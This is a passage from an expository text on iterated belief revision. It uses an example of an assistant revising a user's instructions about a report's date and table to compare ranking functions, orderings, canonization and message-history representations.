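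When the same pattern occurs in instructions, the opposite answer seems right. Suppose a user writes "do exactly one of the two, Friday or the table", then "Friday", then "the table". The user has probably changed their mind about which one they want, so the assistant should include the table and drop Friday, as restrained revision does. Lexicographic revision would make it do both. Since the two cases have the same logical form, no rule that depends only on the ordering and the input can get both right. A designer has to know what kind of messages to expect in order to choose a rule.

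Lexicographic revision also can't express some changes of mind. *Iterated belief revision* proves that it can produce any ordering from a state in which all worlds are tied. But once it has separated two worlds, it can never tie them again. If the input fits both or neither, their order stays the same, and if it fits one, that one goes ahead. A user who once preferred Friday to the table can therefore reverse the preference but can't withdraw it by saying "I no longer mind which". Full meet revision can restore ties, but only by tying all worlds except the most plausible ones that fit the input, which erases every other preference among the tied worlds.

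### How much an ordering adds

Two yes-or-no matters give four possible worlds. These allow 15 consistent belief sets, one for each non-empty set of worlds, and 75 orderings. An ordering divides the worlds into levels and ranks the levels, so the number of orderings of n worlds is the sum of k!·S(n, k) over all k, where S(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n things into k non-empty groups. For four worlds the sum is 1 + 14 + 36 + 24 = 75.

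| Matters | Worlds | Consistent belief sets | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 75 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 | 545,835 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 | about 5.3 quadrillion |

When only one statement p is at issue, the ordering adds nothing, because if the agent accepts p, the world in which p is false must come second. The proof about users A and B therefore needs two independent statements.

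With two matters, 13 of the 75 orderings put pq alone in front. These share the belief set of "p and q" but arrange the other three worlds differently. On learning "not both", the assistant would keep only Friday under three of them, keep only the table under another three, and drop both under three more. Another three each leave a different pair of worlds tied for first among the remaining worlds, and the last leaves all three tied. Together, the 13 orderings give all seven responses that the AGM postulates allow. With three matters, 47,293 orderings share each belief set that settles all three.

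An ordering adds the most information when the rule set is most complete. If the rule set leaves two of the four worlds open, only three orderings are compatible with it, and if it leaves three open, only one is.

### Ranking functions

An ordering records that the user would rather have the table without Friday than neither, but not by how much, which sometimes determines what the assistant should do. In the 1980s, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a richer structure, the ranking function. A ranking function κ assigns a whole number to every world, with 0 for at least one of them. The higher the number, the less plausible the world. The rank of a statement, κ(φ), is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is true. An agent accepts φ if κ(¬φ) is greater than 0, and κ(¬φ) then measures how firmly the agent accepts it.

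Consider two assistants with these ranks:

| World | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| pq | 0 | 0 |
| p¬q | 1 | 1 |
| ¬pq | 2 | 2 |
| ¬p¬q | 3 | 5 |

Both assistants have the ordering pq ≺ p¬q ≺ ¬pq ≺ ¬p¬q, and both accept Friday with firmness 2 and the table with firmness 1. But the first accepts "at least one of the two" with firmness 3, and the second with firmness 5. The second assistant's user might have explained that a report both late and incomplete would be useless.

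Spohn's rule for changing ranks, called conditioning, takes an input φ together with the firmness n that φ should have afterwards:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(φ), if φ is true in w

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬φ) + n, if φ is false in w

The first line lowers the ranks of the worlds that fit the input until the best of them has rank 0, and the second shifts the ranks of the other worlds until the best of them has rank n. The gaps between ranks within each group stay the same, so CR1 and CR2 hold.

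CR3 and CR4 can fail if the agent already accepts φ more firmly than n, because conditioning then weakens φ. Suppose an agent accepts φ with firmness 5, and some world that fits φ has rank 3. Conditioning with firmness 1 moves the best world that doesn't fit φ from rank 5 to rank 1, ahead of the world at rank 3. Darwiche and Pearl's rule avoids this. As Friedman and Halpern describe the 1994 version, the agent leaves its ranks unchanged if it already accepts the input, and otherwise conditions with firmness 1. On Booth and Meyer's account, the Darwiche–Pearl operator satisfies their stronger condition, so hearing an accepted statement again can strengthen it.

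The difference between these accounts doesn't matter for the two assistants, because each of the following messages is new when it arrives. The user writes "leave out the table" (¬q) and then "not on Friday" (¬p), and both assistants apply the rule with firmness 1:

| World | First: start | after ¬q | after ¬p | Second: start | after ¬q | after ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pq | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
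| p¬q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬pq | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| ¬p¬q | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The first assistant ends with neither Friday nor the table, while the second puts the table back in. "Leave out the table" moves ¬p¬q forward by 1 and ¬pq back by 1, so the lead of ¬pq over ¬p¬q shrinks by 2. That lead was only 1 for the first assistant, so the two worlds change places, but it was 3 for the second, so ¬pq stays ahead. When Friday then becomes impossible, the second assistant has to give up either "leave out the table" or "at least one of the two", and it gives up "leave out the table" because it accepts that less firmly.

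No rule that works on orderings alone can produce both results, because the two assistants start with the same ordering and receive the same messages. Whether the second assistant is right depends on how seriously the user meant "leave out the table". If that message had come with firmness 3, the second assistant would also have ended with neither. With firmness 2, a tie would have left it undecided whether to include the table.

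This makes it hard to defend a rule that always uses firmness 1, a choice Friedman and Halpern call ad hoc. Spohn thinks the right firmness depends on the source of the information and on the agent's prior state. For instructions, different firmness values could distinguish "you must leave out the table" from "leave it out if you can". If the firmness is higher than every rank in the state, all the worlds that fit the message go ahead of all the others, so the new ordering is the one lexicographic revision would give.

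Friedman and Halpern also allow a rank of infinity, for worlds that the agent considers impossible. Conditioning on a statement of infinite rank is undefined, so no later message could make the assistant accept it. A designer could use such ranks for prohibitions that users must not override. Spohn left infinite ranks out of his original theory because he didn't want to treat any world as impossible.

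### Are the numbers arbitrary?

It's much easier to understand what it means to prefer one world to another than what it means for the gap between them to be 3. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, takes this objection to his own theory seriously. The theory has to explain how two ranking functions that give the same ordering differ, and he thinks "vague feelings" about the strength of belief would be a poor answer. He compares the problem to utility in economics, where numerical utilities became respectable only after von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them from preferences in 1944.

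*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn, 2008) similarly derives ranks from an agent's behaviour under repeated contraction, in which the agent gives up a belief without accepting its opposite. To give up p, the agent lowers the ranks of all worlds where p is false by the same amount, until the lowest is 0. The ranks it already has determine that amount, so the agent doesn't have to choose a number. Revision is less suitable as evidence because the agent must choose how firmly to accept each input, and that choice affects its later beliefs.

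Suppose the user tells the two assistants "Friday is no longer required", and then "the table is no longer required", without ruling out either.

1. Giving up Friday moves the two worlds without it forward by 2. The ranks of pq, p¬q, ¬pq and ¬p¬q become 0, 1, 0, 1 for the first assistant, and 0, 1, 0, 3 for the second.
2. Giving up the table moves the two worlds without it forward by 1. The first assistant then has 0, 0, 0, 0, and the second has 0, 0, 0, 2.

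With both requests withdrawn, the first assistant has no instructions left, but the second still accepts that it should do at least one of the two. The larger gap therefore represents a requirement to do at least one that doesn't depend on the requests, whereas for the first assistant it was only a consequence of them.

The general method takes any four mutually exclusive statements A, B, C and D, and compares the difference in rank between A and B with the difference between C and D. The agent gives up, in order, whichever of these four beliefs it holds: that neither A nor B is true, neither C nor D, neither A nor C, and neither B nor D. If it then rules out neither A nor D, κ(A) − κ(B) is at most κ(C) − κ(D). Otherwise, κ(A) − κ(B) is greater. With enough such comparisons, Hild and Spohn can determine all the ranks up to multiplication by a constant, much as one can measure relative lengths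 without choosing a unit.

Their result assumes that the agent's contractions obey six laws, which Spohn sets out. One corresponds to Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. Another makes the order irrelevant when an agent stops ruling out two mutually exclusive possibilities. The result also requires many statements, including several mutually exclusive ones at each rank.

The report example is too small for this. No sequence of contractions could distinguish ranks of 0, 1, 2, 5 from 0, 1, 2, 6. Unless a contraction brings ¬p¬q directly to 0, it can bring ¬p¬q forward only by bringing some other world forward just as far. The other worlds can move only 3 steps in total before they all reach 0, so any rank above 3 for ¬p¬q has the same effect.

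Hild and Spohn's reply therefore answers the objection for ranks in a rich enough language, but it doesn't justify the rule that gives every new belief firmness 1. That rule depends on the unit of rank, which their measurements don't fix. An assistant with ranks 0, 1, 2, 4 and another with ranks 0, 2, 4, 8 respond identically to every sequence of contractions. But if both apply the firmness-1 rule to "leave out the table" and then "not on Friday", the first leaves it undecided whether to include the table, and the second puts the table back in. The unit also matters when an assistant takes instructions from two people, because a gap of 2 in one person's ranks need not mean the same as a gap of 2 in the other's.

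### Policies that need more than an ordering

The need for ranks is one reason an ordering may not be enough. Aravanis and colleagues found a more general reason, which is that the postulates allow an agent to respond differently to the same input at different times, even if its ordering is the same each time. In the report example, an assistant could take the first cancellation of Friday lightly and use natural revision for it, but use lexicographic revision for everything afterwards.

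| Message | Ordering afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | pq ≺ p¬q ≺ ¬pq ≺ ¬p¬q |
| "Not on Friday" | ¬pq ≺ pq ≺ p¬q ≺ ¬p¬q |
| "On Friday after all" | pq ≺ p¬q ≺ ¬pq ≺ ¬p¬q |
| "Not on Friday" | ¬pq ≺ ¬p¬q ≺ pq ≺ p¬q |

Every step satisfies C1 to C4. The second message returns the assistant to its original ordering, but the third message has a different effect from the first, despite having the same wording. If the user had written "leave out the table" after the first cancellation, the assistant would have gone back to sending the report on Friday, without the table. If the user writes it after the second cancellation, the assistant neither goes back to Friday nor leaves out the table. An assistant that stored only the ordering couldn't respond differently in the two cases, because it would have no record that Friday had already been cancelled once.

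Aravanis and colleagues construct an example with three yes-or-no matters and four states, two of which share an ordering. An agent moves from one of these two states to the other, and then responds differently to an input it has already received. After one more input, its beliefs leave two worlds open, whereas any agent with only one state per ordering would have to leave three open. Aravanis and colleagues conclude that an ordering isn't enough to represent an epistemic state. They prove that the postulates permit such policies, but a designer may have no use for them.

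Numbers can hold this additional information if we let them stand for something other than firmness. Infinitely many ranking functions share each ordering, so an agent can use different ones to mark different situations. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* shows that even with only four worlds, a suitable revision rule can carry out any computation that a computer can. The rank of one world encodes the machine's current state, the rank of another encodes the contents of its memory, and a series of revisions performs each step. The rule satisfies C1 to C4 throughout. An agent that stored only an ordering of the four worlds would have just 75 possible states, too few for arbitrary computation.

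A rule of this kind is very different from Spohn's conditioning, which keeps the gaps within each group of worlds. Aravanis argues in *Darwiche and Pearl’s Iterated Belief Revision* that revision in Darwiche and Pearl's framework can't always be expressed in Spohn's. How much an agent must store therefore depends on how it revises. Lexicographic revision needs only an ordering, because the current ordering and the next message determine the new one. Conditioning requires the ranks, and the assistant that takes a second cancellation more seriously than the first must also remember whether there has already been one.

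## What is the least an agent must keep for a given way of revising?

An agent can safely forget the difference between two states if that difference will never affect what it believes. Schwind and colleagues turn this idea into an exact test. Take two states E and F and a fixed revision operator, or method of revising states. Feed both states the same finite sequence of inputs and compare the beliefs at the end. If the beliefs agree for every possible sequence, including the empty one, the two states are strongly equivalent:

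Bel(E * φ₁ * … * φₖ) = Bel(F * φ₁ * … * φₖ), for every k ≥ 0 and all inputs φ₁, …, φₖ

If some sequence of inputs leads to different beliefs, an agent that kept the same record for both states would get at least one of them wrong, as happened with users A and B. If no sequence does, the agent can merge the states without affecting its later beliefs. Revising two strongly equivalent states by the same input gives states that are also strongly equivalent, because if some sequence separated the new states, that input followed by the sequence would separate the old ones.

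Whether two states can be merged depends on the revision operator as well as on the states. The two assistants whose ranks for pq, p¬q, ¬pq and ¬p¬q were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 2, 5 ended up with different rule sets after conditioning with firmness 1 on "leave out the table" and then "not on Friday", so their states can't be merged under that operator. They can be merged under natural revision, which uses only the ordering, because both assistants have the same ordering.

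Some operators calculate with unnecessary numbers. Schwind and colleagues describe one that gives rank 0 to the most plausible worlds that fit the input and adds 1 to the rank of every other world. It orders worlds exactly as natural revision does. Any two ranking functions with the same ordering are strongly equivalent under it, so a programmer who implemented natural revision this way would store gaps between ranks that never influence an answer.

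In *Total Preorders vs. Ranking Functions under Belief Revision*, Kern-Isberner, Hahn and colleagues (2024) call the numbers that a ranking function skips "empty layers". Closing these gaps would save space, but it isn't always safe. In *Equivalence and Splitting Techniques for Ranking Functions in Knowledge Representation*, Hahn reports that C1 to C4 don't guarantee that two ranking functions with the same ordering will still have the same ordering after the same revision.

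### Merging the states

Canonization replaces each group of strongly equivalent states with a single state. Schwind and colleagues illustrate it with ten states, Ψ0 to Ψ9, and three inputs, α, β and γ. All other inputs leave the agent's state unchanged. The ten states share only three belief sets, S, S′ and S″.

| Belief set | Original states | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| S | Ψ0, Ψ1, Ψ2 | {Ψ0, Ψ1} and {Ψ2} |
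| S′ | Ψ4, Ψ5, Ψ6, Ψ7 | {Ψ4, Ψ5} and {Ψ6, Ψ7} |
| S″ | Ψ3, Ψ8, Ψ9 | {Ψ8, Ψ9} |

Ψ3 drops out because the operator isn't defined on it. Ψ0 and Ψ1 merge because an agent in either state goes on believing S whatever inputs it receives. An agent in Ψ2 also believes S, but some sequence of inputs will change that belief, so Ψ2 stays separate. Ψ4 and Ψ5 merge because each input takes them to states that also merge. The five remaining states reproduce the behaviour of the original operator. For example, an agent in Ψ5 that receives β and then γ ends up in Ψ9, while the merged agent goes from {Ψ4, Ψ5} to {Ψ8, Ψ9} and has the same beliefs. Every operator has such a reduced version, and no equivalent operator has fewer states.

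Computer scientists minimize finite automata in the same way. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. To make the automaton as small as possible, they merge all states that give the same result for every continuation of the string. An agent with a revision operator is a similar machine, except that it reads messages and outputs a belief set. Schwind and colleagues compare their construction to bisimulation, a relation between two systems in which each can match every step the other takes. They prove that two operators are equivalent when the states of each can be translated into states of the other while preserving the current beliefs and, up to strong equivalence, the effect of every input.

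If there are finitely many states, the usual procedure for minimizing an automaton works here. It first groups the states by belief set, then splits any group in which some message sends two members to different groups, and repeats until no group splits. For an assistant that uses lexicographic revision on all 75 orderings of the four worlds in the report example, grouping by rule set gives 15 groups. The states of users A and B after two messages start in the same group, and the message "not both" separates them. One round of splitting separates all 75 orderings, because any two of them disagree about some pair of worlds, and a message true only in those two worlds gives them different rule sets. So the assistant can't merge any of the states. The same argument applies to natural revision, and to any other operator that covers all 75 orderings and satisfies the AGM postulates for states.

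### Counting the states behind each belief set

Since only behaviour counts, a state's label can equally well be an ordering, a list of numbers or a serial number, as long as the operator maps each label to the right next one. The number of labels available for each belief set, which Schwind and colleagues call the degree of the state space, limits a representation. In the ten-state example, canonization lowers the degree from 3, 4 and 3 for the three belief sets to 2, 2 and 1.

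Schwind and colleagues' main theorem is that degree measures expressiveness. One space can carry every operator that a second can if and only if it has at least as many states behind every belief set. That many states are enough because we can give each state of the second space its own counterpart with the same beliefs in the first, and copy the transitions. That many are also necessary, provided that some operator on the second space keeps all its states distinct. They prove that such an operator exists whenever the second space has no more states than there are infinite sequences of binary digits. An agent with a finite vocabulary could not use more states than that, because it only has to give one of finitely many belief sets in response to each finite sequence of inputs.

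The theorem makes it possible to compare the standard structures by counting. For two yes-or-no matters the degrees are:

| State space | One world left | Two left | Three left | All four open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief sets alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear orders | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total preorders | 13 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking functions | infinite | infinite | infinite | 1 |
| Rational rankings | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
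| Preorders with a binary sequence | uncountable | uncountable | uncountable | uncountable |

Each space below linear orders can do everything the space above it can, and more. Only belief sets fall outside this chain, because neither they nor linear orders can do everything the other can.

An assistant that stores a linear order, which has no ties, always has a complete plan and can't represent "on Friday, with the table still open". Total preorders allow ties and therefore open questions. They also add seven states for each fully decided rule set. Ranking functions add gaps of any size between ranks, so infinitely many ranking functions correspond to each belief set that excludes at least one world. Only the ranking function that gives every world rank 0 excludes nothing.

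Borges, Konieczny and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Change on Rational Rankings*, assign a rational number to each world, with the highest number for the most plausible. They use rational numbers so that they can insert a new level between two existing ones without changing any other world's rank, which is impossible between consecutive whole numbers. Their space is more expressive than that of ordinary ranking functions because it drops the requirement that the lowest rank be 0. Whole-number ranks without that requirement are just as expressive. Both spaces have many states in which the agent believes nothing in particular, such as all worlds at 1 or all worlds at 2, while ordinary ranking functions have only one.

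Such states are useful for agents that change their minds gradually. An improvement operator makes an input more plausible each time it arrives but doesn't always accept it at once. Suppose an assistant of this kind has no instructions yet, and the user writes "on Friday" and then "not on Friday". The assistant may again have no instruction about Friday, but it can be in a different blank state, where it needs more input before it accepts an instruction. An agent that always accepts its input can't return to a blank state once it has accepted anything of substance.

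The last space pairs an ordering with an infinite sequence of binary digits, which can hold a complete table of responses. One could number all the finite sequences of messages and use four digits for each to record which of the 15 rule sets would be in force after that sequence. Schwind and colleagues prove that this space can represent every operator, and that any less expressive space leaves out even some operators that satisfy C1 to C4.

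The four postulates are reasonable, but they allow an agent to need more states than there are whole numbers. Consider an assistant that starts with a strict ordering and an infinite sequence of binary digits. For each message, it uses natural revision if the next digit is 0 and lexicographic revision if it is 1, then discards the digit. Nobody would want such an assistant, but every step satisfies C1 to C4. If two of these assistants have the same ordering but different digits, some series of messages will lead them to different beliefs, so their states can't be merged.

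### How few states will do?

Sauerwald and Thimm (2024), in *The Realizability of Revision and Contraction Operators in Epistemic Spaces*, give two conditions that determine whether a collection of states allows an agent to satisfy the AGM postulates. First, each world must have a state that leaves only that world open. Second, if some state leaves a set of worlds open, each subset of that set must also have a state that leaves exactly that subset open.

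If a message is true in only one world, the agent must settle on that world, by success and consistency. If a message narrows down the open worlds without contradicting the agent's beliefs, the agent must keep exactly the open worlds that fit it, by inclusion and vacuity. With both kinds of state, the agent can put all worlds in one fixed list, narrow down the open worlds whenever the message fits some of them, and otherwise move to the first world on the list that fits.

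Sauerwald and Thimm's example for two matters has five states, one for each world and an inconsistent one for contradictory messages. Without contradictory messages, four are enough. Suppose the worlds are listed in the order pq, p¬q, ¬pq, ¬p¬q. An assistant that plans neither Friday nor the table and hears only "on Friday" will add the table too, since pq comes first. That is presumptuous, but the AGM postulates allow it. The assistant can also violate C2. If it plans the table without Friday and hears "both" and then "not both", it ends up with Friday and no table, although "not both" alone would have changed nothing.

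Under C2, the agent must keep more. Suppose a user writes, in this order, "with the table, but not on Friday", "on Friday, without the table" and "on Friday, with the table". Each message is true in only one world and moves that world to the front. By CR2, the other three worlds stay in the same order. The assistant therefore ends with the ordering pq ≺ p¬q ≺ ¬pq ≺ ¬p¬q, whatever state it started in. With other messages of this kind, the user could produce any of the 24 strict orderings, and each world comes first in six of them. The agent can't merge states with different orderings, so any operator that satisfies the AGM postulates for states and C1 to C4 needs at least 6 states behind each fully decided rule set.

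Schwind and colleagues prove the general bound: an agent needs at least (2ⁿ − 1)! states for n matters, which is 5,040 for three matters and about 1.3 trillion for four. Their version of the class also requires that rewording inputs never change the beliefs, however many revisions follow. An agent can keep just this minimum, since natural and lexicographic revision never create a tie if there was none to begin with.

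However, an assistant usually begins without any instructions, and then the minimum is 13 orderings for each fully decided rule set. Starting from four tied worlds, a user can produce any ordering by narrowing them down in steps. The first message rules out the worlds that are to come last, the second rules out those just before them, and so on. User A did this by writing "on Friday" and then "both". Each message is consistent with the rule set at the time, so inclusion and vacuity determine which worlds are in front, and CR2 preserves the order of the rest. The assistant must therefore be able to represent all 75 orderings, including the 13 for each fully decided rule set. Natural and lexicographic revision on all preorders need exactly this many.

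Some operators based on ranks need infinitely many states. Suppose an assistant uses the version of Darwiche and Pearl's rule in which repeating an accepted statement strengthens it by 1. The ranks of pq, p¬q, ¬pq and ¬p¬q are 0, 1, 2 and r, where r is at least 3. The user writes "leave out the table" several times, and then "not on Friday". The first message about the table moves ¬p¬q down to r − 1, and each one moves ¬pq up by 1, so after k of them the two worlds have ranks r − 1 and 2 + k. For the table to stay out when Friday is dropped, ¬p¬q must have the lower rank, which takes r − 2 messages about the table. That is 3 messages if r is 5, and 498 if r is 500. States with different values of r therefore can't merge, although they all start with the rule set "Friday and the table", and the splitting procedure would go on forever. Schwind and colleagues prove the stronger result that no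 two ranking functions can merge under two other operators, which shift ranks by one step at a time.

With two yes-or-no matters and no contradictory messages, the total number of states therefore varies widely:

| Way of revising | States needed |
|---|---|
| Always have a complete plan, and use one fixed list to resolve conflicts | 4 |
| Keep only the last message when there is a conflict | 15 |
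| Natural or lexicographic revision, starting from a strict ordering | 24 |
| Natural or lexicographic revision, starting without instructions | 75 |
| Ranks that grow with repetition | infinitely many |

### When are ranking functions enough?

In *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl’s Epistemic States*, Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2022) had already shown that ranking functions can't represent every operator that satisfies C1 to C4. Some operators can't be represented on any countable space, meaning one whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But ranking functions are enough if every state can be reached from a single blank one by a finite number of revisions. In *On Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Revision*, Konieczny (2023) calls this assumption "very natural".

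The result holds because the degrees in ranking functions provide enough labels for the agent's states. With a finite vocabulary, only finitely many inputs differ in meaning, so we can number all the finite sequences of them and the states they lead to. Every belief set except the blank one has infinitely many ranking functions that can serve as labels. The blank belief set has just one such function, which the assumption ensures is enough. An agent that may have several blank states that behave differently needs rational rankings instead.

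The assumption suits an assistant because a conversation starts without instructions, and everything the assistant stores about it comes from a finite number of messages. The assistant that uses up binary digits violates the assumption only because we let it start with any digit sequence. If one sequence were built in, the assistant would pass through countably many states, and ranking functions could label them all.

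A label need not measure how firmly the agent holds anything, though. Under the 2022 result, the designer can choose any rule for moving from one ranking function to the next, and Spohn's conditioning is only one option. The user doesn't have to supply numbers either. Konieczny mentions several operators that build up ranks from a blank state using only the messages.

### Choosing the policy first

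A designer therefore has to decide how an assistant should revise before asking what it should store. If the designer requires only C1 to C4 and a single blank start, an assistant handling two matters could need anywhere from 75 states to infinitely many, depending on its revision policy. The designer will build one assistant with one policy, and has to find the minimum for that policy.

A designer who is undecided between two revision policies, or might later switch, should store enough information to run either one. Suppose a company's assistant uses natural revision and stores only orderings. If the company later decides that repeated requests should count for more, it can't recover from the orderings how often each user repeated something. If it had stored ranks, it could easily have derived the orderings from them.

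Canonization is also only a definition, and for infinite spaces there may be no procedure for carrying it out. For example, the operators in *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* can run any computer program. Deciding whether two states of such an operator can be merged may require deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in every case.

The test is also strict because it counts every sequence of messages equally, however unlikely. Two of the 13 states behind "Friday and the table" may differ only in how they would respond to a message no user will ever send. A designer who knows which messages can arrive could merge more states than the theorems allow.

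The theorems also assume a finite vocabulary fixed in advance, but users bring up new matters as they go along. In the report example, once the user says the report should be in French, there are eight worlds instead of four, and the assistant needs far more states.

The number of binary digits needed to record a state grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible states, so seven digits are enough to distinguish 75 orderings. A strict ordering of all 1,024 worlds for ten matters takes about a kilobyte, but one for thirty matters takes nearly four gigabytes. Almost all of that would be wasted on an ordinary conversation, because twenty user messages can bring the assistant into only a tiny fraction of these states. If the assistant always starts in the same state, those messages determine its current state, and they fit on a single page.

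## Can past instructions be stored instead, and which may be forgotten?

An assistant could keep a list of the messages it has received, in order. Lehmann (1995) built a theory of belief revision on this idea in *Belief Revision, Revised*. The sequence of inputs is the epistemic state, and a function Bel assigns a belief set to every finite sequence of consistent statements. After two messages, user A's state is the sequence p, p ∧ q, and user B's is q, p ∧ q. Because the sequences differ, Bel can assign them different belief sets after both users write "not both".

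Whether it does so depends on the postulates for Bel. Lehmann proposes seven, which Friedman and Halpern restate in their critique. The first three extend AGM's closure, consistency, success and inclusion to sequences. The other four compare histories. In the notation, σ is any sequence of earlier inputs, ρ is any sequence of later ones, and a dot joins one input to the next.

I4: If φ ∈ Bel(σ), then Bel(σ · φ · ρ) = Bel(σ · ρ).

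I5: If ψ implies φ, then Bel(σ · φ · ψ · ρ) = Bel(σ · ψ · ρ).

I6: If ¬ψ ∉ Bel(σ · φ), then Bel(σ · φ · ψ · ρ) = Bel(σ · φ · (φ ∧ ψ) · ρ).

I7: Bel(σ · ¬φ · φ) ⊆ Cn(Bel(σ) ∪ {φ}).

Since I4 to I6 hold for every ρ, they allow the agent to edit its history permanently. By I4, it can skip an input that it already accepts. By I5, it can delete an input if the next one implies it. By I6, if an input doesn't conflict with the agent's beliefs, the agent can replace it with the conjunction of that input and the previous one. By I7, an agent that hears ¬φ and then φ must not end up with any belief that it wouldn't get by adding φ to the beliefs it had before either input.

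Berger, Lehmann and Schlechta's 1999 theory treats A and B alike because I5 reduces both histories to p ∧ q. I6 extends this to separate requests. If a third user writes p and then q, I6 replaces q with p ∧ q, and I5 then deletes p. A fourth user who writes q and then p also ends up with p ∧ q alone, so all four must get the same response to "not both". Lehmann's agent stores a history, but it can merge any run of compatible inputs into one statement, so the history holds little more information than a rule set would.

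Lehmann regarded I5 and I7 as the main additions to AGM and as hard to reject. The 1999 theory keeps I5 but gives different answers for the sequences "p, q" and "q, p", which rules out I6.

### Skipping what the assistant already accepts

Inclusion and vacuity imply that revising a consistent belief set by something already in it changes nothing, a rule the philosopher Hans Rott called "beyond controversy". I4 resembles this rule but also covers what the agent will believe after later inputs.

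Friedman and Halpern's counterexample to I4 is the user who repeats "on Friday" before writing "not both". Suppose the messages before "not both" are p ("on Friday"), q (the request for the table) and p again. The third adds nothing to the rule set, so I4 lets the assistant leave it out of the stored history. But if the assistant leaves it out, it will favour the table as the latest request, whereas it would have favoured Friday with the repetition stored. Lexicographic revision gives these two answers, so an assistant that revises this way needs to record repetitions.

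I4 also causes trouble when the user has never made the request before. A rule set contains everything that follows from the instructions, and a user may ask explicitly for something that already followed. Suppose the messages are:

1. "Do at least one of the two" (p ∨ q).
2. "Not on Friday" (¬p).
3. "Include the table" (q).
4. "On Friday after all" (p).

The first two messages imply that the report includes the table, so I4 lets the assistant skip the third. The stored history then ends with ¬p followed by p. By I7, the assistant may accept only what follows from p ∨ q and p, which doesn't settle whether the report includes the table. The user explicitly asked for the table and never withdrew the request, yet Lehmann's postulates require the assistant to drop it. Lexicographic revision by all four messages keeps both Friday and the table.

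Friedman and Halpern argue that nobody can judge postulates such as I4 without first saying what the inputs are and how the agent gets them. They don't conclude that I4 is wrong for every agent. If a network fault delivers the same message twice, the assistant should skip the second copy because it is no evidence of what the user wants, whereas a person who repeats a request usually has a reason.

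### Working out what is in force

Storing the history makes revision trivial, but the assistant must then work out its instructions from a list that may contradict itself. *Relevance Sensitive Non-Monotonic Inference on Belief Sequences* (Chopra, Georgatos and Parikh, 2000) proposes a procedure for this. To answer a question, the agent goes through its past inputs from most to least relevant to the question, taking the newest first among equally relevant ones. It keeps each input that is consistent with those it has already kept, then answers yes if the kept inputs imply that answer.

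If all inputs are equally relevant, the agent works backwards from the newest, skipping any input that contradicts those it has already kept, and ends up with the same beliefs as lexicographic revision would give. Suppose a user writes "on Friday", then "neither Friday nor the table", then "at least one of the two". The assistant keeps the third message, skips the second because it contradicts the third, and keeps the first, so the report goes out on Friday again. An assistant that had stored only the rule set after the second message would have no reason to prefer Friday to the table.

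Chopra and colleagues count an input as directly relevant to a question if the two share a yes-or-no matter, and as less relevant if only a chain of other inputs connects them. This helps when a user takes back part of a message. Suppose the user asks for a report "on Friday, with the table" and then writes "in French, without the table". If the assistant worked backwards from the newest message, it would keep the second, skip the entire first message because the two conflict over the table, and forget about Friday. If it selected messages by relevance instead, it would use only the first to decide whether to send the report on Friday, and the answer would be yes.

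However, the answers may not form a rule set. If someone asks the same assistant whether to include the table, both messages are relevant, the newer one takes precedence, and the answer is no. But if someone asks whether to send the report on Friday without the table, the assistant again keeps only the second message, which doesn't settle whether to send it on Friday. So it says yes to Friday and no to the table, but has no answer about the combination. Chopra and colleagues accept that answers to different questions may rest on incompatible information, because people also think about unrelated subjects separately. This is a serious drawback for an assistant that has to produce a single report.

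### Four ways to store an ordering

An assistant that revises an ordering of worlds can also store the ordering as a history of messages. *Representing states in iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) compares four ways to store an ordering. The first lists all pairs of worlds w and v such that w is at least as plausible as v. The second writes one formula for each level of the ordering, starting with the most plausible. The third and fourth store a sequence of messages that would produce the ordering if all worlds started tied, the third by natural revision and the fourth by lexicographic revision.

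Each kind of representation can express every total preorder, but their sizes differ greatly. The table compares user A's ordering after two messages with the ordering produced by lexicographic revision by ten independent instructions about things such as date, language and length.

| Method | User A's ordering | Ten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of worlds | 11 pairs | 524,800 pairs |
| One formula per level | 3 formulas | 1,024 formulas |
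| Natural-revision history | 2 messages | at least 1,023 messages |
| Lexicographic history | 2 messages | 10 messages |

The last column follows from how worlds are ranked under lexicographic revision. The order of two worlds depends on the newest message that is true in one and false in the other, and the world where it is true comes first. If there is no such message, the worlds are tied. Any two of the 1,024 worlds differ on at least one of the ten instructions, so no two are tied and each has its own level. With twenty instructions there would be more than a million levels.

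A natural-revision history can't avoid this growth, because each message adds at most one level, so m messages create at most m + 1 levels. This bound also makes it easy to convert such a history into a list of levels. To convert a list of levels into a history, the assistant treats each level as a message, going from least to most plausible. For user A's ordering, the messages are "not on Friday", "on Friday, without the table" and "on Friday, with the table". Nobody sent these messages, but each moves one level to the front, so together they produce the right ordering under either kind of revision.

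A list of levels and a natural-revision history therefore convert into each other, and both convert into a lexicographic history, without exponential growth. Converting a lexicographic history into either of the other two can cause exponential growth. The list of pairs always grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no matters, because it includes every world.

An assistant that uses natural revision doesn't necessarily need more memory. It can store the ten instructions as they arrived, and they produce only eleven levels. But if the user then cancels the fifth instruction, the assistant also forgets the five that came after it.

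### When the oldest message can go

A history grows with every message, so shortening it eventually becomes useful. An input is redundant if deleting it leaves the resulting state unchanged. In *Can we forget how we learned?* (Liberatore, 2024), that state is the whole ordering of worlds, not only the current rule set. The paper gives an exact condition for when the oldest input is redundant under lexicographic revision, starting with all worlds tied.

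The oldest message affects the order of two worlds only if the same later messages are true in both. The assistant can therefore delete the oldest message exactly when knowing which later messages are true in a world always settles whether the oldest is true there. Otherwise, some two worlds agree on every later message but differ on the oldest, and the assistant must keep it to order them.

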